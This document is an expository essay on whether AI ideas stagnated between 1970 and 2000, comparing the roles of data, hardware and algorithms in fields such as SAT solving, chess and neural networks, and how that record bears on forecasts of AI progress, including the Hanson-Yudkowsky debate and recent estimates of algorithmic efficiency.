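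These results show only what more data could have done before 2000. Banko and Brill found that the average training collection in papers at a leading workshop on large text collections hardly grew between 1995 and 2000, although the amount of text online was growing very fast. So any gains on those standard tasks in the late 1990s must have come mostly from better methods. Researchers were comparing methods on a million words when, at least on this task, using ten million would have brought a larger gain than a change of method.

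### Automated reasoning without training data

A satisfiability solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false statements and looks for a way to meet them all. Engineers use these solvers for tasks such as checking circuit designs. The solvers have no training cases, so progress can come only from better methods or more computing power. The usual method until the mid-1990s dated from the early 1960s. The solver guesses that one statement is true, works out what follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to the latest guess and tries the opposite.

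Clause learning, which the solver Grasp introduced to this approach in 1996, makes use of the contradictions. Take a party with six possible guests and four conditions:

1. If Ann and Dan both come, Eve comes.
2. If Ann and Dan both come, Eve stays away.
3. If Ann comes without Dan, Finn comes.
4. If Ann comes without Dan, Finn stays away.

Suppose the solver guesses that Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan come, in that order. Eve must then both come and stay away, which is a contradiction. The older method tries leaving out Dan, but this leads to another contradiction, over Finn. It then leaves out Cara and tries again with and without Dan, and later repeats all of this without Ben. It hits eight dead ends before it reconsiders Ann, although Ben and Cara have nothing to do with either contradiction.

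A solver with clause learning traces the first contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. It adds a condition, or clause, that Ann and Dan cannot both come, and returns directly to the guess about Ann. This condition now excludes Dan. Finn then causes a second contradiction, from which the solver deduces that Ann cannot come. The solver hits two dead ends instead of eight. With 20 irrelevant guests in place of Ben and Cara, the older method could hit about two million dead ends, while clause learning would still hit only two.

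Berliner's chess program CAPS-II had also passed back a description of why a line failed. But that description might not apply in the next position, whereas a learned clause follows from the original conditions and so stays valid for the whole search.

The speed-ups could be enormous. Grace reproduces timings in seconds that João Marques-Silva, one of the two creators of Grasp, had collected:

| Problem | Posit (1994) | Grasp (1996) | Chaff (2003) |
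|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17.47 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

Grace warns that it is unclear whether the solvers ran on the same hardware. This hardly matters for the largest speed-up, because the second problem became about 15,500 times faster to solve in two years, and computers that doubled in speed every year would account for only a factor of four. The choice of problems is a bigger concern, because Marques-Silva had picked the problems in a similar collection of his to illustrate fast progress. In the solver competitions from 2007 to 2011, where Grace could compare the best times on the same practical and handmade problems, solving time fell by only 19% a year.

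Later researchers ran the old solvers again. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, gave solvers 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Two of the six solvers show the pattern:

| Problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |

Twenty years of hardware improvements let Grasp solve three more problems and Glucose 82 more. Hardware therefore accounts for 3% of the total gain of 115 problems if the computer changes first and 71% if the solver does, with an average of 37%. These two estimates differ much more than the chess estimates do. Most of the software gain came after 2000, so the table is better evidence of how methods and machines interact than of what happened in the 1990s.

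The advantage of Grasp, the first clause-learning solver, also depended on the problems. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran 30 years of solvers on identical hardware. Grasp ranked above the winner of the first competition, held in 1992, on problems from 2002 and 2011, but below it on problems from 2019 to 2021. They found that solvers usually improved slowly from year to year, with a jump every three to five years.

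### How the fields compare

The largest measured gain in satisfiability solvers in the 1990s came from better methods. For choosing between easily confused words, the gain came mostly from data, since a mediocre method with a thousand times more text outperformed the best method with the original amount. But researchers made that gain only in 2001, after leaving the text unused for years.

Speech recognition and translation needed both new methods and data, and the methods had to come first. Recordings could improve a program of hand-written rules only if a person studied them and wrote better rules. Once a program could estimate its own probabilities, every new recording could improve it. Data therefore became more useful after the change of method, much as faster machines became more useful to chess programs after alpha-beta pruning.

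IBM's speech group and the chess teams had large machines early, but most researchers didn't have much computing power until the 1990s. Cheap machines, large shared datasets and statistical methods then reached them within the same few years, so it is especially hard to tell how much each contributed to that decade's gains.

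## Does reliance on data and search show that ideas had stagnated?

The argument that AI ran short of ideas between 1970 and 2000 has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs improved mostly because they had more data and computing power.
2. Important new ideas would have produced clear gains of their own at the time.
3. So researchers had few important new ideas.

The first premise, that progress came mostly from data and search, is roughly right for the record chess machines, wrong for satisfiability solvers and unproven for medical diagnosis. Even where it is right, better methods could still have contributed a lot. Chess programs gained about 1,300 rating points. If better methods supplied only 30% of that, or 390 points, that would be enough for a program to score about 90% against its predecessor. The second premise, that such reliance shows ideas had stagnated, has a bigger problem,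 because an idea can appear long before anyone has the data or the machines to use it.

### What Minsky and McCarthy complained about

Marvin Minsky said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, explains that Minsky was accusing the field of avoiding its hardest problem, general human-level intelligence. The example was common-sense reasoning, where Davies saw only one great project under way, Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of everyday facts. Davies worked in AI and had come to share much of the dissatisfaction.

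Minsky still held this view at a panel reported in MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), where he credited the 1960s and 1970s with a lot of progress and added, "Then something went wrong." He said that no robot could go in and repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors, while students were excited about robots that played basketball or soccer. *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), by Minsky, Singh and Sloman, had argued more specifically that most researchers had retreated from common sense, and that each had developed a special technique that did well on one class of problems and poorly on almost everything else. Push Singh had already published "Why AI Failed" in 1996, which, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies*, called for a move away from piecemeal research.

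Minsky's objection differs from the stagnation argument. A field in which each researcher develops a special technique has plenty of ideas, but he objected that they addressed the wrong problems.

John McCarthy's complaint about computer chess comes closer to a charge of stagnation. McCarthy (1989) wrote in a draft paper that chess programming had "rarely pursued scientific objectives" and had become more like a sport and a business. He expanded on this in *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred flies for racing since 1910, producing some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

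He described three things that human players do and that programs would need for harder problems:

- They examine only the promising moves. Early programs did this too.
- They reject moves by analogy. An early Soviet program dropped a move if a similar one had failed in a parallel position, unless something new might rescue it.
- They divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy expected people to play almost as well on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where programs could no longer search deeply.

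Tournament programmers gave up the first two because they could win more games with computing power. McCarthy therefore wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on the same model of computer.

McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needed far less computation than Deep Blue used, as Hippke's tests of Stockfish 8 later confirmed. Stockfish saves some computation by searching unpromising moves less deeply, a method related to the move selection that tournament programmers had dropped and Berliner had defended in 1974. McCarthy was less accurate about Go. He thought that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary", but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a separate procedure for doing so.

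If McCarthy's history is correct, it also counts against the second premise. Researchers had these ideas, but the ideas didn't improve tournament results, so ratings would not show them.

### Six methods and their delays

The history of neural networks gives the clearest case of an idea that had to wait. The Perceptron of the late 1950s had one layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such a network can represent. Take again an illness that patients have exactly when just one of two tests is positive. The network adds a weight *a* if the first test is positive and a weight *b* if the second is, and answers "ill" when the total exceeds a threshold θ. To get every patient right, it needs

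a > θ, b > θ, a + b ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

The first two conditions make a + b greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the third cannot hold, no matter how many patients there are or how fast the machine is.

A middle layer allows the network to detect when exactly one of the two tests is positive. One unit detects that at least one test is positive, another detects that both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. But patient records contain the right answer only for the output, so a program needs a method for setting the weights in the middle layer.

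Communications of the ACM traces the answer's breakthrough to a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Their method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, which gives an output of 6, and the right answer is 5. A small rise in the second weight would raise the output by twice as much, and a small rise in the first would raise it by three times as much. The program lowers each weight in proportion to its effect, say to 2.98 and 1.97, and the output falls to 5.87. It repeats this over many examples. (A real network also bends the values between layers, because otherwise two layers could do no more than one.)

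Two other methods made such networks practical for particular kinds of data. In a 20-by-20-pixel image, connecting every pixel to 400 units in the next layer takes 160,000 weights. A **convolutional network** instead moves one small filter across the image. A 5-by-5-pixel filter has 25 weights, and a network that learns to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. **Long short-term memory** (LSTM) deals with sequences such as speech. If the error signal shrinks by 10% at each step back through the sequence, only 0.003% remains after 100 steps, too little to learn from. An LSTM network has memory cells that can carry the signal back almost unchanged.

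The other three methods on the list are not designs for neural networks. Temporal-difference learning trained TD-Gammon. A **support vector machine** separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. **Bayesian networks**, which Judea Pearl of the University of California developed, record which facts depend directly on which others. A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient would need 2^20 − 1 numbers, more than a million. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 20 × 2^3, or 160. The Leeds program for abdominal pain had avoided needing such a large table by treating all the signs as unrelated.

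| Method | Date | What it could do by 2000 | When it became widely important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986, with forerunners in the 1970s | Read digits on cheques, train TD-Gammon | From about 2012 |
| Bayesian networks | 1988 | Reason with uncertain evidence in many fields | 1990s |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | Play backgammon near the level of the best humans | Mid-2010s, when programs learned to play video games |
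| Convolutional networks | Late 1980s | Read digits on cheques | From about 2012 |
| Support vector machines | 1995 | Compete with neural networks at reading digits | Around 2000 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Solve artificial test problems | Mid-2010s, in speech recognition and translation |

The dates for the last two methods come from TechTarget's *The history of artificial intelligence* and from *Timeline of Major Events*. *Timeline of Major Events* dates LeNet-5, the model for later convolutional networks, to 1998.

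Neural networks had practical uses before 2000. Bell Laboratories began training them on postal digits in the mid-1980s, and NCR built them into its commercial cheque readers in 1996. Yet Communications of the ACM describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s. One reason, according to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*, is that they outperform simpler methods by a wide margin only when there is a lot of data. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that suited them, did not appear until 2009. Slow computers were another obstacle. Moravec estimates that a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990.

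One of Minsky's own examples illustrates the delay. The notes for his 2008 talk *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* state that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Within a few years, convolutional networks could do so reliably, and their basic design dates from the decades he had called brain-dead.

So the second premise fails for four of the six methods, because most of their gains came more than a decade after the idea. Bayesian networks and support vector machines spread quickly. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years of Pearl's 1988 book.

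The list is biased, since anyone compiling it today will choose ideas that succeeded. For example, a 1996 textbook presented artificial life, the study of evolving programs and simulated creatures, as one of three main approaches to AI, but the field later faded. The six methods show that the period had important ideas, but not how productive it was compared with other periods.

### The ages of algorithms and datasets

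In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to measure such delays. According to the summary in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016), the key algorithm behind a well-known advance was about 18 years old on average, while the key dataset was less than 3 years old. He suggested that a lack of good training data might have held back many breakthroughs more than a lack of algorithms.

beSpacific's *Datasets* quotes how he chose his cases: they were "the most publicized AI advances over the past thirty years". Every case is therefore a success. A dataset that lay unused for 15 years, or never led to anything, could not raise the average. Such neglect happened, as when researchers on confusable words kept training on about a million words although far more text was available.

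The comparison also makes whichever ingredient arrived last look like the bottleneck. Suppose an advance in 1998 needed an algorithm from 1980, a dataset from 1996 and a computer from 1997. By this reasoning, the computer was the bottleneck because it was the newest, although the advance needed all three.

The delay between an algorithm and an advance also depends on which algorithm is considered key. For the image recognisers of 2012, the delay is 26 years counting from the 1986 paper on backpropagation, but 14 counting from LeNet-5. Choosing a key dataset raises the same difficulty. Deep Blue, among the most publicised advances of those thirty years, had a database of grandmaster games but relied mainly on search. TD-Gammon needed no dataset, and it came about four years after the learning method it used.

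If a lag of 18 years is nevertheless about right, it weakens the stagnation argument. An idea from 1982 would then produce results in 2000, and most later ideas would do so after the period had ended. The gains made by 2000 would mainly be evidence about ideas from the 1970s and earlier.

### Sutton, Brooks and the place of human ingenuity

Sutton bases *The Bitter Lesson* on a pattern he sees in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first and gives them satisfaction. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress. The breakthrough comes from people who instead use more computing power for search or learning. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their computers will stay the same, although computing becomes far cheaper in slightly more time than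 a typical project takes.

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise objects anywhere in a picture, because learning to do so from examples would have taken many times more computation. People also choose a network's structure and training procedure, and they label the pictures. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red, but it is difficult to judge an object's true colour from its pixels. Brooks argues that if engineers fix this with more labelled pictures, they are building in knowledge just as surely as if they had programmed the colour correction.

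His other objections concern the resources that networks need. A network may need millions or billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies can afford to train the biggest networks. The computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Chips were also improving more slowly, and designing special chips to compensate takes yet more human analysis. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises the reply as denying that anyone has ever seen pure search or pure learning succeed.

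Brooks has a good case on design, and Sutton partly concedes it by noting that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The point about labels is weaker. In the soybean study, rules learned from the pathologists' diagnoses did better than rules written from their explanations. An expert who labels examples supplies knowledge without having to put it into words. As for cost, companies have trained far larger networks since 2019, and the results have kept improving.

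Neither writer's position implies that ideas stopped mattering, because more computing power improves results only if a program can use it. A hand-written grammar on a machine 1,000 times faster gives the same analysis of a sentence, only sooner. On faster machines, chess programs could search about twice as many extra plies with alpha-beta pruning as without it. In speech recognition, by Sutton's own account, computing power helped when "a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means required ideas. Preferring general methods means preferring ideas that give better results each time machines improve.

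Counting the general kinds of method in AI is too coarse a way to detect stagnation. Sutton names only two that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and Shannon and Samuel had described both by 1959. A sceptic could therefore object that the years from 1970 to 2000 added no new kind, but the same is true of the years since, during which AI has changed enormously.

### Three tests of stagnation

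Stagnation could mean that new methods brought no gains when data and hardware stayed the same, that programs solved no new kinds of problem, or that no idea from the period later proved useful.

Methods such as Logistello's improved evaluation function and voting for decision trees brought gains on fixed data and hardware. Hand argued that most such gains were small in practice, but in diagnosis, small gains could also mean that the records contained little more information to extract.

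For comparison, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counted improvements in 113 families of algorithms from across computer science that textbook authors had considered important. It counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. A family contained eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 of the later ones were improvements. By this standard, long periods without an improvement are normal. The standard is also so strict that it can miss the methods that matter most in practice. Alpha-beta pruning would fail it, because with the worst possible order of moves it still scores every position. Clause learning would fail too, since some problems still take it exponentially long.

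Programs also solved new kinds of problem. Lecture slides from the National University of Singapore list several from the 1990s:

- A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for decades.
- A vehicle drove itself 98% of the time between Pittsburgh and San Diego.
- In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used a planning program for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo.
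- NASA let a program on board a spacecraft schedule its operations.
- A program called Proverb solved crosswords better than most people.

The drive is less impressive than it sounds, because the program only steered while a person worked the pedals. All five tasks were also narrow. Tesauro, the creator of TD-Gammon, says in IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* that games present "closed or trivial problems". But critics can always call a task trivial once a program has done it. According to Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005), people in the 1960s thought computers would never beat humans at chess because it required intelligence, then lowered their opinion of chess when computers began to win.

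The six methods show that some ideas later proved useful, but only with hindsight. Somebody judging AI in 1999 would have seen a field in decline. Grants had become harder to get, and attendance at the main conferences had fallen from its 1986 peak to its lowest point around 1999. Communications of the ACM nevertheless argues that AI became more varied in this period, because the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones.

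### Common sense and general language understanding

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that thirty years of much faster machines and much more text brought little visible progress towards the goal Minsky had in mind. According to American Heritage, nobody in the 1970s could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. In 2008 Minsky still wrote that no program could answer the questions a four-year-old can.

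McCarthy had identified the same gap in the expert systems of the 1980s. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, he called these programs "brittle" because they lacked abilities that almost every person has. The programs were hard to extend beyond their original task and usually could not recognise their own limits.

The computer scientist Peter Kassan, writing in *Skeptic* magazine in 2006, illustrated the difficulty with two sentences by Terry Winograd, who worked on language programs at MIT. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they feared violence", and in the other, "because they advocated violence". "They" probably means the committee in the first sentence and the group in the second. Both sentences have the same grammar and the same words just before "they", so neither a grammar nor IBM's three-word counts could determine whom it refers to. A reader needs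 to know how committees and protesters usually behave.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to supply such knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and predicted that within ten years it would hold 30% to 50% of "consensus reality" and learn by reading on its own. The target for 2001 was knowledge as broad and deep as a person's. Cyc had more than 1.5 million facts and rules by 1997, but it met none of these targets. Lenat's main collaborator, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said the next year that people generally viewed Cyc as "a failed project". Kassan objects that nobody could have checked the first target, since nobody knows how to measure consensus reality.

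Most AI researchers worked on ideal reasoning or behaviour rather than humanlike machines. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) classified 996 works of AI research cited in the leading textbook. Of these, 987 (99%) aimed at ideal reasoning or behaviour and only 27 at thinking or acting like a human, with some overlap. She concluded that the field had made very little progress towards the humanlike machine that Alan Turing had predicted for the year 2000, and that it could not measure its progress at all without an agreed goal. The 99% partly reflects her source, a textbook built around programs that act rationally. Still, if few people work on a problem, slow progress on it is weak evidence about whether the field as a whole could produce ideas.

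Explanations for the slow progress differ. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of AI* blames a shift from basic research to applications before the technology was ready. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), Brooks writes that researchers were brilliant and hard-working, but the goal was very hard. Kassan claimed that nobody would know what to do even with unlimited computing power, because "there aren't any programs".

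That was nearly true in 2006, but researchers at the University of Montreal had published a neural language model in 2000. IBM's counts treat "ship" and "boat" as unrelated words, so the program learns nothing about boats from text about ships sinking. The Montreal model represented each word as a list of numbers and learned similar lists for words used in similar ways, so it could apply what it had learned about one word to similar words. Kassan dismissed neural networks, partly because typical ones had no more than 64 inputs. Much larger neural networks now interpret sentences like Winograd's and answer questions about children's stories without a hand-written store of common sense.

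These descendants also use the Transformer, a 2017 design, so in this area the sceptics can fairly say that an important idea was still missing in 2000. It is less clear whether language understanding was impossible without that idea or only needed more computing power. The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues suggests the latter, at least for the performance targets they tested, since the older LSTM could reach them with more computing power.

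## What has this record been taken to imply about future AI progress?

Forecasts also depend on whether language understanding required a new idea or only more computing power. If progress follows hardware and data, forecasters can project it from the growth of both. If it depends on rare ideas, they can't, because nobody can predict when those ideas will come. And if researchers need fast machines to find new ideas or to benefit from them, forecasters can't project ideas and computing power separately.

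If computing power stopped growing, the effect on AI progress would depend on whether new algorithms need larger machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If that factor is 3, programs improve as if computing power grew 15-fold a year. Without growth in computing power, programs would still gain a factor of 3 each year if ideas arrive independently of it, but progress could almost stop if new methods pay off only on larger machines.

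### Moravec's hardware forecast

Moravec based his 1998 forecast on hardware. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

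Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. By his figures, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible.

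But he had no independent evidence for the figure of one thirtieth, and the computing power needed for champion-level chess depends on the program. Hippke's tests suggest that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, which ran at little more than 100 MIPS. An estimate based on that program would have put the requirement thousands of times lower.

Errors of this size move the date by decades at most, because hardware grew exponentially. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program in 1998 ran at 500 MIPS, about 17.6 doublings short of the required 100 million MIPS. Computers would reach that speed in 2024 if speed doubles every 18 months, or in 2033 if it doubles every two years. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date shifts by ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years.

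Moravec underestimated how much companies would spend on computers for AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone would devote a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to work that people could do, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates on its *Publications* page that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Such spending is worthwhile because a program trained once on a large computer can be copied to any number of smaller ones, as Moravec himself had pointed out.

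### Many small gains or a few insights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought Moravec had greatly overrated the importance of hardware. From 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether an AI that improved its own design could become vastly superhuman within weeks or even hours. MIRI published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

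According to a later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so he attributed most of the difference between the species to better algorithms. If the same holds for AI, a program that finds the right algorithms could improve suddenly without new hardware.

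Hanson drew the opposite lesson from AI's history. He argued that new designs were mostly rearrangements of old ones, and that successes came "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to rely mainly on vast knowledge and computing power, which take time to accumulate.

The review agrees with Hanson on this point because of what happened in image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for other programs. Grace quotes an email in which Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, calls AlexNet "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. LeCun credited the success to very efficient use of graphics chips, which let the team train the network in about a week on one machine and spend eight months trying variations.

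Still, Hanson's rule did not tell him which old method to back. He considered Cyc promising in 2008, while Yudkowsky dismissed it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to a number, *k*, which measures how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, a gain of 100 units leads to another of 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. If *k* is 1.5, the gains are 100, 150, 225 and so on, and the total grows without limit. One argument for a low *k* is that most tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of speed added about as many rating points as the previous one, or fewer.

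Yudkowsky's main objection to such evidence was that human researchers did not become smarter as their programs improved, so we may learn little about an AI that improves itself from the history of chess programs. He wanted forecasters to model the causes of progress instead of extending past trends. But his own case for a high *k* also relied partly on the past. He argued that evolution had not needed longer and longer periods to produce each large gain in the intelligence of human ancestors.

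According to its release note, MIRI published Grace's 2013 report to inform this dispute. Grace wanted to know whether algorithms improve smoothly or in jumps, and how much of the gain comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. She suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

Grace's survey found mostly small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve, with algorithms contributing 50% to 100% as much as hardware. This favours Hanson's picture of many small gains. Grace cautioned that her estimates are probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the fields that improve fastest, and that she had far more data on results than on the work behind them. She also expected AIs doing research to be more productive than human researchers, so past rates might not hold. A smooth curve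 also does not rule out important insights, as the occasional jumps in satisfiability solvers show.

### Does computing power produce ideas?

Hanson noticed in an early draft of Grace's report that hardware and algorithms had improved at roughly similar rates, even though huge companies develop hardware and small groups develop most algorithms. In one production-planning test, calculations became 43 million times faster over 15 years, about 1,000 times from faster processors and 43,000 times from better algorithms.

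In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* (2013), Hanson suggested that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but cannot test most of them on slow machines. He later added that they may already know better methods that are too demanding for small computers. On either explanation, faster hardware would lead to better algorithms. He concluded that governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research, and that self-improving algorithms had less scope for huge gains.

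He also derived a test of whether hardware drives algorithmic progress. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster, but computers could still use more of them at once. If hardware is the driver, methods that divide work among many processors should keep improving at the old rate, while methods that proceed one step at a time should improve more slowly.

The record before 2000 supports the second mechanism better than the first. Neural networks and voting among decision trees did need more computing power than most earlier researchers had. But backpropagation and several other lasting methods date from the 1980s, during the decades when researchers had 1 MIPS of computing power. Those decades should have produced few ideas if researchers needed fast machines to discover them. Slow machines seem to have delayed the use of ideas more than their invention, although nobody knows how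 many other ideas went untested.

### Measuring algorithmic progress since 2012

Recent studies mostly measure how much computing power it takes to train a program to a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as that level. Training a network to match it took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied ImageNet and found faster progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their result as a halving of the required computing power every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months.

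For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) used the results of hundreds of published models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could explain this gain. They removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing power it needed. Even after adding estimates from other research for improvements they could not test, they accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

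They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and extended the trends to about 10^22 operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. This gave a gain of about 3,360-fold, made up of three factors:

- **352** from replacing the LSTM with the early Transformer.
- **3.7** from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers following the earlier rule used too little text.
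- **2.6** from all the other improvements combined.

The first two factors grow with scale and make up 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms would have improved only about 20-fold. Hardware improved about 32-fold in ten years, so a developer with small machines would have gained more from hardware, while the largest developers gained far more from algorithms.

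The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million adjustable weights, and the trends extend about 100,000 times beyond the largest LSTM tests, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the total. Studies of published models cover large models but usually assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) openly makes this assumption because it lacks the data to test it.

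The highest estimates measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. According to a reply on LessWrong, the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used an unusually large amount of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year, including improvements in training after the initial stage of learning from text.

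| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions in language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Epoch AI | Language models, all stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
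| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 16 to 60 times |

### Better algorithms or better data?

The estimates for language models, except that of Gundlach and colleagues, can count better training data as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data produced most of the recent gain, on the grounds that few true changes of algorithm had made a large difference. One data technique, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training computing power. The 3% excludes the computing power used to train the larger model.

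Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the kind of experiment that would have settled the question for computer diagnosis. They trained every combination of seven model designs and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The two gains seem to overlap. If they were independent, together they would give a factor of about 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because test scores were close to the sum of the two effects.

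The advantage of data may also shrink at larger scales. Small models can store little, so they benefit most from carefully selected text. Many design changes matter because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot detect.

"Data" also means something different here than it did for the collections of patient records. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the 2025 collection, researchers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the newer collections come from the same archive of web pages, and therefore much of the gain came from how researchers chose data, not from having more of it.

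*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machine, and 8 from better data. These are guesses, but they show how data could be the largest single factor without accounting for most of the gain.

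Progress in the most capable models has come mainly from more computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that computing power grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Some developers also needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability, so companies' private methods may matter more than shared ones.

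### What carries over from before 2000

Better methods and faster computers still reinforce each other, as pruning and faster hardware did in chess. Small tests can still mislead, as they did in research on choosing between easily confused words. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a major invention may look modest until somebody tries it at great expense.

The chess rating curve is a poor guide to the pace of modern AI. Chess has a ceiling of perfect play, and work on chess programs did little to improve programs for diagnosis or translation. Today, systems for many tasks share one basic design, as Hanson had expected, so an improvement in one can spread quickly to others. Most researchers before 1990 also had roughly constant computing power, whereas companies now increase theirs several-fold each year.

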